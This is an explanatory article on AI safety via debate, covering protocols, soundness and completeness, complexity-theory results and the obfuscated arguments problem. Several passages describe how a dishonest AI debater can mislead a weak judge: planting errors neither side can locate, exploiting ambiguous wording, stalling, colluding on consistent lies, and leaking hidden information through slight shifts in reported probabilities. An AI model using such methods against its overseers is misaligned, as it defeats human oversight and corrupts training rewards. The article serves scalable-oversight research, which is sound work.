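# When do honest debaters win? The assumptions behind AI debate protocols

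## What does it mean for an honest debater to win?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, the study of how to give accurate feedback to AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

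In ordinary training on human feedback, a person rates the AI's outputs. People can rate a robot's backflip without being able to do one themselves, but their ratings are unreliable when an output contains a flaw too subtle for them to notice. In debate, a second AI tries to find the flaw and explain it. The second AI can also invent flaws, and the first can explain away real ones, so the method depends on truth having some advantage in the argument. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they add that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. Theorists have since proved versions of the claim, each under certain conditions on the judge, the debaters and the question.

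### From verdict to reward

A debate protocol sets who says what, in which order, and how the judge's verdict becomes a reward. In the simplest protocol from 2018, both debaters see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction as simple as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

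Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran training of this kind at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. One debater, Alice, writes a solution, the other, Bob, writes a critique, and a smaller language model judges. The researchers sample the judge's verdict eight times. If six verdicts favour Alice, Alice receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The rewards add up to one rather than zero, but the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game. Reinforcement learning then makes the moves that earned a high reward more likely in later debates. Alice and Bob are the same model under two different prompts, so neither has more raw ability.

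The verdict therefore serves the same purpose as a correct-answer label in ordinary training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a source of reward labels, and compares the labels of a judge who has followed a debate with those of a judge who has seen only the answer. Researchers differ on whether the debate is still necessary after training. Irving and colleagues would let the trained system answer without a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, keep the debate running without a human and trust Alice's output as long as Bob points to no flaw.

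An honest debater is one that gives the correct answer and follows the truthful strategy that the protocol prescribes. It counts as honest whatever its motives, even if it argues truthfully only because truth earns reward. Either debater can be the honest one. If Alice's solution is right, she is honest and Bob, who has to attack it, is dishonest. If her solution is wrong, the roles are reversed.

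### A dispute over a code change

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software engineering. An AI system, Alice, submits a large pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. A human expert could review every line, but training requires verdicts on too many such changes for experts to review them all this way. So a second AI, Bob, reviews the code and criticizes it.

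Bob claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. Alice traces the function's execution on that input step by step and argues that it returns the right value. Bob picks one step, a call to a library function, and claims that the library does not behave as Alice described. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the production environment runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can now settle the matter in a minute by looking up the version number, without understanding the pull request.

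The judge's impression partway through a debate is a poor guide to who should win. Someone who stopped the debate when Alice produced the documentation would probably have ruled for Alice, and wrongly if Bob is right about the version. Irving and colleagues therefore end a debate only when a debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure. They also hold the debaters to one line of argument. If Alice couldn't answer Bob's point about the library version and said instead that the function hardly matters, Alice would have conceded the point and should lose. This rule keeps the debate short because the judge sees only one path through all the possible arguments about the code.

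The judge can use one path to assess the whole change only if the debaters chose that path well. When Bob's best attack fails, that is some evidence that the thousands of lines nobody mentioned are sound, because Bob had every incentive to find a better attack there. It is very weak evidence if Bob was incapable of finding the real bug.

### Completeness and soundness

Two guarantees make "the honest debater wins" precise. Completeness means that a debater defending a correct answer can win whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that an honest opponent can beat a debater who defends a wrong answer. Both terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

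Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper defines winning with two numbers, completeness and soundness. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and Alice argues for yes while Bob argues for no. The protocol has completeness *c* if, whenever the true answer is yes, an honest Alice gets the judge to accept with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does. It has soundness *s* if, whenever the true answer is no, an honest Bob keeps the probability of acceptance to at most *s*, whatever Alice does. The definition requires *c* to be above one half and *s* below it. Even a small gap can be enough, because repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens it. If the honest side has a two-in-three chance of winning each debate, and the outcomes are independent, it wins a majority of three debates 74% of the time and a majority of eleven 88% of the time.

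Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A judge who rejects every pull request is perfectly sound, because no bug gets through, but the company never ships anything. Approving everything achieves completeness just as trivially. Neither judge is useful for training, because Alice would get the same reward for good code and bad. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the researcher Beth Barnes remarked that soundness was never the hard part of the problem she had described, since a judge can get it by ignoring every argument that might conceal an unfindable flaw. The hard part is achieving soundness without also rejecting the honest arguments that look the same.

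Soundness failures are dangerous because they lead training to reward false answers. Completeness failures leave correct answers unrewarded, which makes the protocol useless for those questions but not dangerous. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, accept some completeness failures. The protocol they have in mind gives no answer to questions that fail one of its conditions, and they add that it would not be very useful if a large share of the relevant questions went unanswered.

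### Every question, or most of them

A worst-case guarantee holds for every question, while an average-case guarantee holds over a distribution of questions, such as the pull requests a company expects to see, and allows failures if they are rare in that distribution. A worst-case guarantee can still be probabilistic, because the protocol itself may flip coins. In that case, the protocol must succeed with at least a certain probability on every question.

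Suppose that debate training brings Alice to submit correct code in 99% of cases. Over 10,000 pull requests, that leaves 100 faulty ones, and all 100 could be changes to the login system. Buhl and colleagues design their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, around this limit. It bounds only the share of mistakes, so it applies only to low-stakes deployments, where a small number of mistakes cannot do great damage. Their example is an AI research agent in an offline data centre that its developers reset at regular intervals. A bound on the average would give little assurance about an agent that could do irreparable harm with one action.

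### Dominant strategies and Stackelberg equilibria

The other distinction concerns what a debater must know about its opponent. A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a weaker condition in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, observes it and plays a best response. The leader chooses its strategy to get the best outcome for itself, given that response.

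In an invented example, Alice can submit correct code, code with a bug in the parser, or code with a bug in the networking part. Bob has time to test only one of the two parts, and he loses whatever Alice gains. Under lenient scoring, a bug that Bob misses earns Alice 2 points, because the faulty version looks faster than the correct one. Under strict scoring, Alice loses points for each part that lacks its own convincing tests. A buggy part can't have such tests, so a bug that Bob misses earns her 0.

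| Alice submits | Lenient, Bob tests parser | Lenient, Bob tests networking | Strict, Bob tests parser | Strict, Bob tests networking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bug in parser | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Bug in networking | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Under strict scoring, correct code gives Alice her highest score whichever part Bob tests, so honesty is dominant for her. Under lenient scoring it isn't dominant, because if Bob always tests the parser, a networking bug scores 2 and correct code scores only 1. As the leader, Alice should still choose honesty. If she commits to a bug in either part, Bob tests that part and she gets −1. If she tosses a coin between the two bugs, she averages ½ whichever part Bob tests, which is still less than the 1 she gets for correct code.

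But that reasoning assumes that Bob responds well. Under lenient scoring, correct code is Alice's best choice only while Bob tests the parser between one third and two thirds of the time. If Bob drifts outside that range during training, Alice does better by lying until Bob adjusts. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) argue that training towards dominant strategies is in practice much more stable than training towards Stackelberg equilibria. The example suggests why, though their paper is theoretical and does not test the claim. They want both debaters to have dominant strategies. Bob's would be a routine, fixed in advance, that does at least as well as any other against every submission Alice might make, and no routine in the table does this.

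Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that they use the weaker notion, and have Alice commit to a strategy first, because of how their proof works. An Alice that always answers correctly does well against any Bob, so she can safely commit first. They must construct the honest Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against a copy of herself, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed.

The two distinctions are independent, so there are four versions of the claim that honesty wins. The strongest is that honesty is a dominant strategy on every question, and the weakest is that honesty is part of a Stackelberg equilibrium on most questions.

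### The judge as an oracle

Theorems about debate usually model the human judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. In the code example, the question is "does production run the version in the documentation?" An algorithm can ask the oracle questions but can't look inside it, which seems right for human judgment, since nobody can read the program that a person runs. The oracle can also represent other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings. In some theorems it always gives the same answer to the same question, while in others its answers vary at random, as people's do.

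This modelling choice limits what a verifier can check with only one prover. Some of the best-known theorems of complexity theory show that a weak verifier can check the work of one powerful prover, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out that these theorems become false once the computation can consult a black box. Efficient checking is still possible if two provers compete, which is a theoretical reason for using debate.

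The debaters also query the oracle, but their queries represent predictions of the human answer, since a trained language model already has a good deal of knowledge about how people answer questions. Only the judge's queries require a person to answer, so their number measures the human labour needed for each training example. The oracle's answer counts as the truth, so the oracle model leaves out human errors, such as a judge misreading the version number.

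### Separate budgets

The 2023 definition separately counts the honest debaters' running time, the judge's running time and the number of questions put to human judgment, and it sets no limit on the dishonest debater. The judge's running time must be small because debate is meant to save human attention, which is scarce. The honest debater's running time must be realistic because training cannot reward play that no model can produce. The limit on the dishonest debater determines how strong an attacker the theorem covers, so a guarantee is better when it allows the dishonest debater more running time and requires less of the honest one.

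A single figure for "the compute of the debate" would hide the most important case, in which the dishonest debater needs far less compute than the honest one. Suppose Alice can plant a bug in an hour and Bob needs a thousand years to find it. Perfect play would expose the bug, but no training run will ever reach perfect play. When both debaters are copies of one model, the honest one has no extra compute to close that gap. The problem doesn't arise in the 2018 proposal, because its main theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how much more compute an honest Bob needs than Alice.

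### Five assumptions and four protocols

The value of these guarantees depends on five assumptions. The judge has to answer the small questions at the end of a debate correctly (judge accuracy). The honest debater has to be roughly as capable as the dishonest one (relative strength). The original question has to break into smaller claims that the honest debater can answer and that end in something the judge can check (decomposition). Small errors in those claims must not overturn the conclusion (stability). The honest debater needs enough compute to carry out its winning strategy (compute).

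Four protocols handle these assumptions differently. In the original 2018 debate protocol, the debaters trade statements until they narrow their dispute to a point the judge can settle. In doubly-efficient debate, from 2023, one debater writes out the entire argument and the other picks a step for the judge to check. In prover-estimator debate, published in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, one debater, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims, the other, Bob, gives each a probability, and Alice chooses which probability to dispute. In Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol, Alice breaks up the claim and answers every part, and Bob either objects that the conclusion is too sensitive to those answers or draws one of them at random, with calculated odds, for further debate.

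## Why does honesty win when the debaters have unlimited compute?

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They proved a version of it for an idealized debate in which the judge is a fast algorithm that never errs and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

"AI Safety via Debate" introduces the idea with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska", but the judge can't tell from this answer alone whether a better destination exists. So Bob may name an alternative, and he wins if the judge prefers it. Alice can be sure of winning only if she names the best destination at the start, so two moves and one comparison can settle a choice among a thousand places. This works if the judge can rank any two destinations correctly. If not, the debate has to run longer, as the dispute over the code change did.

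### From P to PSPACE

The theorem uses three classes of problems from complexity theory. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, finding a way to seat 200 wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table may take very long, but checking a finished seating plan is quick. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. For example, an algorithm can work out who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play by trying every line of play in turn and reusing the same memory, though this may take exponential time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every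 problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most theorists believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and match these classes to the number of moves in a debate. With no moves, H answers the question itself, which gives P. With one move, Alice supplies a proof and H checks it, which gives NP. With two moves, Alice's statement has to hold up against every reply Bob could make. Each further move adds another "there is" (Alice's choice) or "for every" (Bob's choice). Theorem 1 of the paper states that debate reaches all of PSPACE if the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, meaning that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer.

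The proof takes only a few lines because it relies on a textbook result. Any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a chain of alternating choices followed by a quick check:

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice picks the values that follow "there is" and Bob picks those that follow "for every". The answer to the question q is "yes" exactly when Alice can force a win. Debates of this kind can only settle questions in PSPACE, because an algorithm could work out the winner by trying every possible transcript, storing only one at a time.

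The mathematics was not new when Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian had studied two competing provers with unlimited computing power in 1997, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Irving and colleagues proposed using the game to train AI systems.

### A tree worked by hand

Suppose Alice claims that a company can host its web service at a site where, whichever part fails, one of two engineers can repair it. In the debate, Alice picks the site, then Bob picks the part that fails, then Alice picks the engineer. The judge then checks whether that engineer can repair that failure at that site.

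| Site | Failure | Can Carol repair it? | Can Dan repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Disk | No | Yes |
| North | Network | No | No |
| South | Disk | Yes | No |
| South | Network | No | Yes |

We can find the winner by working backwards from the last move. Alice makes that move, so she wins in any row that contains a "yes". Bob chooses the row. If Alice has picked North, he chooses a network failure and wins. If she has picked South, both rows contain a "yes", so she wins whatever he chooses. Alice therefore opens with South. Her claim is true, and the judge looks at only one of the eight entries.

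If Dan could not repair the network at South, the claim would be false, and Bob would win by choosing a network failure at either site. Changing that one entry reverses the result, and optimal play leads the judge to an entry that reveals the change.

A debate of 100 moves with two options each has 2¹⁰⁰ possible endings, about 10³⁰, but the judge still examines only one. Alice knew that South was the right opening only because she had worked backward from every ending below it in the tree. In the longer debate, the same method would require a debater to examine all 10³⁰ endings.

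### Halving a false count

Many arguments consist of a claim supported by smaller claims, even though few look like board games. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to a very large number. An algorithm can quickly test whether any one number is prime, but there are far too many numbers to test them all. So Alice states a total for the whole range and for each half, and Bob picks the half whose total he says is wrong.

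Suppose the range is 1 to 16, which contains six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and Alice claims seven. She says that four are between 1 and 8 and three are between 9 and 16. The first count is right and the second is one too high, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again challenges the second count. She claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob challenges 15–16, and Alice has to name the prime. She names 15, and the judge rejects it because it is divisible by 3.

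If Alice's total is false, at least one of the totals she gives for the two halves must also be false, so she can move the error but can't remove it. If her total is true, she can give true totals at every step, and Bob has nothing to challenge. The judge does some addition and tests one number. A range of 16 numbers takes four rounds of halving, and a range of 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 100.

Debaters can check a long simulation in the same way. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues warn that this works only if the simulation is deterministic. If each step involves random noise, Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result would almost never occur. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the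 question, removes the problem in theory. Irving and colleagues doubt that realistic debaters could learn to play that version, especially when the simulated system is chaotic.

### What the theorem assumes

Both sides have to play optimally. Alice's claim about the web service is true, but she loses if she opens with North. In the version where the claim is false, Bob loses if he replies to South with a disk failure. Either debater may be the honest one, so both need to be able to find the winning moves. The theorem does not cover nearly optimal play. Irving and colleagues hope that nearly optimal debaters would still try to be honest and would only miss some arguments, but they call this "far from a solid argument".

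To play optimally, a debater must know which subclaim is false. At every round of the prime-counting debate, Bob had to know which half Alice had miscounted. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, the best counting algorithm the paper cites takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵. A debater with unlimited compute can do the count. A debater who guessed at each round would follow the error to the last round with probability 1 in 16 in the small example and 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ in the large one. A debater with limited compute may therefore know that a total is wrong but be unable to show where.

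The judge must also be right about the final question. If the judge wrongly believed that Dan could not repair the network at South, Bob would steer the debate to that question and defeat a true claim. Such mistakes do more damage under optimal play, because a debater who would otherwise lose will look for an ending that the judge gets wrong. Irving and colleagues list the error-free judge and the unlimited debaters among the simplifications that better theory should remove.

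The rewards must be zero-sum. If the protocol rewarded both debaters whenever both appeared honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward, because the judge has no independent way of recognizing honesty. Under zero-sum rewards, Bob gains by exposing Alice's lie and gets nothing for going along with it.

The debate must also be long enough to reach a question that the judge can settle. If a game can last longer than the 100 moves a judge is willing to follow, Irving and colleagues would let Alice argue that 100 moves are too few to resolve it. She must then defend that claim by avoiding defeat for 100 moves while Bob tries to win sooner. Without this requirement, debaters could claim ignorance about every question.

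Even when these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only the verdict. If both sites had been suitable, Alice could have won with either, and the rules would not have determined which one she chose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this freedom in a formal model of doubly-efficient debate, where Alice reports a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. She can shift each report slightly, in a direction that depends on a hidden fact unrelated to the question. Her chance of winning stays acceptable, while the information the transcript carries about that fact can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes an additional check for deviations that persist over many rounds, which limits this strategy but does not make the transcript confidential. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from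 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats as open the related problem that a system might pick, from several solutions that look equally good, one that causes harm later.

### How much does the judge have to read?

Theorem 1 requires the judge's work to be polynomial, but a polynomial amount of reading can still be far too much for a person. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how little reading is enough. It considers a function f that takes an input of n bits and returns 0 or 1. One debater argues for 0 and the other for 1, and their transcript can be as long as they like. The judge can read individual bits of the input and the transcript, and can decide where to look next based on the bits already read. The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of bits the judge has to read, in the worst case, under a protocol in which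 the honest debater can always force the right verdict.

The idea of a judge who reads only selected parts of a debate goes back to 1990s work by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) describes this work as the start of research on probabilistic debate checking. The judge in the 1990s work used coin flips, whereas the judge in the 2026 definition is deterministic.

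Suppose a circuit of two-input AND and OR gates computes f. Alice and Bob can debate its output by walking down the circuit as if it were a game tree. Alice claims that an AND gate outputs 0, so she points to an input of that gate that is 0. If this input comes from an OR gate, Bob has to point to an input of the OR gate that is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit plus the final input bit, so a circuit with a thousand levels requires reading 1,001 bits.

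The second method requires much less work from the judge. Alice writes out the output of every gate in the circuit. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks that gate alone. This method is called cross-examination, and the 2023 doubly-efficient protocol already used a version of it.

A circuit with three gates is enough to show why the device works. The input bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1. Gate 1 is the AND of the first two bits, gate 2 is the AND of the last two, and gate 3 is the OR of gates 1 and 2. The correct values are 0, 1 and 1, but Alice claims that the final output is 0. If she writes the correct values for gates 1 and 2, then gate 3 is plainly wrong, because the OR of 0 and 1 is 1. If she changes gate 2 to 0 so that gate 3 looks right, gate 2 is wrong, because both its inputs are 1. A false output always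 requires at least one faulty gate, since a circuit in which every gate is right gives the right output. If Alice's values are all correct, any gate that Bob names will pass the check. (Should she write 1 as the final output, Bob just points to it, because she has conceded.)

The judge needs log₂(circuit size) bits to read the number of the gate, and three more to read the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. The debate query complexity is therefore at most log₂(circuit size) + 3. That is 23 bits for a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, a little over a million, and 33 bits for a circuit of 2³⁰ gates, about a billion. The judge checks only one gate, and 20 of the 23 bits in the first case just identify it. The second method makes the transcript longer, because Alice has to write a value for every gate.

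Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the device to the judge's work. For any PSPACE problem, Alice and Bob first hold the debate from Theorem 1. The judge would normally read the whole transcript and run a polynomial-time check, which a polynomial-size circuit can perform. Instead, Alice writes out every gate of that circuit and Bob points to one. The logarithm of the circuit's size is at most a constant multiple of log n, so the judge reads O(log n) bits.

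The converse also holds, so the functions that debate can decide with O(log n) queries are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the algorithm also receives a polynomial-length string of advice, which can depend on the input's length but not its content. The proof of the converse uses the fact that a judge who reads *a* log n bits can reach fewer than n^*a* different positions across all possible answers. The debaters can therefore shorten the debate to polynomial length, and a polynomial-size lookup table, supplied as advice, can describe everything the judge might do.

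The same counting argument gives a lower bound. If f depends on all n of its input bits, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, because with fewer the judge could never read some of the input bits, whatever the debaters said. A judge who chooses at random which bits to read, and who may err up to a third of the time, still needs to read at least log₂ n − 3.

The paper says that an input of a million bits requires "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem. That figure fits the lower bound, since log₂ of a million is about 20, but the upper bound also depends on the size of the judge's checking circuit. The upper bound is 43 bits for a circuit with n² gates and 63 for one with n³. Both are still tiny for a transcript of that length. But they measure only how much the judge reads, and a person may need a long time to understand a single step in an unfamiliar argument.

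Only the judge's work is reduced. The definition still gives the debaters unlimited power, and for a general PSPACE problem they have to play the 2018 debate optimally before Alice can write out a single gate of the judge's circuit. That may mean searching an exponentially large tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether O(log n) queries are still enough when the debaters' compute is limited. The debaters do much less work when the question itself has a circuit of manageable size. If the circuit has a million gates, Alice evaluates all of them, and Bob can find any error by doing the same and comparing his values with hers.

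## What goes wrong when both debaters have limited compute?

If Bob doesn't have enough compute to recompute every gate in Alice's circuit, he may be certain that her answer is wrong and still not know which gate to name. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in debates between people, a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can feasibly locate. Li and colleagues describe this problem as the "major obstacle" that earlier theoretical work on debate ran into.

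### A number that nobody can factor

In the standard example, the debaters argue about whether a number x is prime. x is the product of two large primes, but neither debater knows them.

A computer can easily find out that x is not prime. If an odd number x is prime, then 2 raised to the power x − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by x. That remainder is quick to compute even when x has hundreds of digits. For x = 91, the remainder of 2⁹⁰ is 64, so 91 is not prime. This calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines the same idea so that a composite number has almost no chance of passing. But nobody has published a fast way to find the factors of a large number, and the RSA cryptosystem relies on this.

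Alice claims that x is prime. She splits the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. If x is 91, she might use nine intervals: 2–10, 11–20, and so on up to 81–90. Seven of her nine claims are true, but the claims about 2–10 and 11–20 are false because those intervals contain 7 and 13. Bob picks an interval, Alice splits it into smaller ones and makes the same claim about each, and they continue until they reach a single number. The judge divides x by that number, and Bob wins if it is a factor.

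Bob can win the debate about 91 by trying every division, but he can't do that for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number with two very large prime factors. If Alice halves the range in each round, it takes about 2,000 rounds to reach a single number. Bob knows that one factor is below the square root of x, so he can make roughly the first thousand choices correctly. He has to guess the rest, and his chance of guessing them all correctly is about 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10³⁰⁸. A reliable way to choose the correct half every time would also be a way to factor x. Without one, he will almost certainly end at a number that doesn't divide x, and the judge will check it correctly and rule for Alice.

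Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that at least one of Alice's claims is false, but neither knows which. Alice doesn't need to know, since she can write "no factor here" beside every interval. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that at most two of her claims are false however many intervals she uses, so Bob can do no better than check them all.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular argument would defeat debate. Bob could present the primality test with a proof that it works. Barnes told the podcast host Filan (2021) that such a proof would be fairly short, and that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of x. The judge could also learn to reject any argument that amounts to a search for factors. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about arguments on ordinary subjects, where the judge has no such clues.

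### Debates between people

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates that a team at OpenAI held in the second half of 2019, with human experts standing in for capable AI systems. The debaters knew physics, but the judges knew little of it. One debater defended the correct answer honestly, while the other defended a worse answer. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little mathematics but confuse most people. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the debate.

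At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or asked new ones. The team had trouble getting careful judgments from online workers, but even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

The team then gave the debates a fixed structure. Each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims and objected to the opponent's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. This made it harder to avoid a question, but it exposed a problem with ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg"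 could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air. The ice alone does displace more water, but the water would spill over only if the ice and air together displaced more, which they don't. Whichever step the honest debater challenged, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that made that step true.

The team's answer was cross-examination. The protocol saves a copy of each debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it doesn't know which meaning would now be convenient. If the copies consistently say "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they consistently say "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks. If their answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.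 (The method of writing out every gate of a circuit has the same name and also makes a debater commit in advance, but it doesn't involve copies.)

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team devised substitutes. In one, the debaters rewound the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question. If the debaters have unlimited compute, cross-examination extends the 2018 theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

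Dishonest debaters could also stall by steering the debate to the same question again and again, so the team later deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing where to go next. An honest debater who knows where the lie is can regain those points by exposing it, but a debater who is only stalling keeps losing them. The team also let debaters give probabilities and scored them on accuracy. An honest debater who was unsure which of two claims was false could then say that each had an even chance of being true but that they could not both be true.

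All these rules help an honest debater who knows what is wrong but can't get the judge to look at it. Barnes had a different problem when she played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was fairly sure that without friction both would squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. Playing the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther. Bernoulli's principle also assumes that no energy is lost, so the argument had to be wrong somewhere, but as the honest debater she could not find the bad step.

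In August 2020 Barnes advertised for people skilled in physics, argument and deception to try to beat trained honest debaters. That December, Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, someone could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of these arguments it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without examining every claim.

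The new rules don't solve this problem. A payment lets Bob choose where the debate goes next, but he has no basis for choosing. Conditional probabilities let him say accurately that one of two claims is false, but the judge still doesn't know which to check. Cross-examination catches a debater who gives inconsistent answers, but Alice can stay consistent in the primality debate because every copy of her would say "no factor here" about every interval.

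There is little evidence of how often this happens. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had written several such arguments and judged from reading them that a practised debater could produce more, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same work, calling obfuscation "a likely attractor state in some settings", meaning that play may tend towards it. The human debates make this plausible, but they cannot show what reinforcement learning would produce.

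### A recipe for hiding an error

Barnes and Christiano also describe a method in formal logic that works for any subject. Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and she makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

If A is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second is true because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. So exactly one of the two claims is false, but a debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which one.

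When Bob challenges one of them, Alice introduces another 50–50 statement and splits the challenged claim into two more. She words them so that both are true if the challenged claim is true, and exactly one is false if the challenged claim is false. After two rounds there are four possible final claims, one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128, still with only one false, so Bob has a 1 in 128 chance of reaching it by guessing.

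In the physics debates, the dishonest debater used a looser version. It looked for a statement about the problem that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, had about an even chance of being true otherwise, and sounded like something an honest debater would say. It then argued that the statement was true and supported the wrong answer. After many repetitions, it was either defending something true or had accumulated enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

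### Why can't the judge distrust long arguments?

A judge could reject any long argument that a single error would overturn, but many honest arguments are also long and fragile. Experts often rely on concepts and intuitions that a layperson lacks, and explaining them takes many steps. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments about physics puzzles for comparison, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out.

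Suppose two arguments each have 100 steps and need every step to be right. One is sound, and the other is obfuscated, with one error that neither debater can find. If the judge checks one step at random, the sound argument will always pass and the obfuscated one will pass 99% of the time. If the judge checks ten steps, the obfuscated argument still passes 90% of the time. The judge would have to check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the error.

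The judge can't rely on what the debaters say about the steps either. When Alice presents the obfuscated argument, an honest Bob says that there is an error somewhere but that any given step has only a 1% chance of being the wrong one. When Alice presents the sound argument, a dishonest Bob can say the same. In both debates Alice says that the final step is certainly right and Bob says that it is 99% likely to be right, so the judge would need to tell 99% from 100% to decide between them. In the honest physics arguments, the largest disagreement about any final claim was roughly 100% against 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident before they could favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of them.

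Even a judge who knew the exact probability that each step is right couldn't work out the probability that the whole argument is right. If an argument has 100 steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right could be anything from 0% to 99%. It is 0% if there is always exactly one error, about 37% if errors occur independently, and 99% if the steps are either all right or all wrong. The judge can't tell which case holds by looking at one step, so for arguments of this form it has to give up either soundness or completeness.

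Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can still trust an argument if random checks would probably expose a flaw. This holds for short arguments and for those that fail only when many steps are wrong. If a 100-step argument fails only when at least 20 steps are wrong, checking ten steps at random has about a 90% chance of finding an error when the argument fails, compared with 10% if a single wrong step is enough to make it fail.

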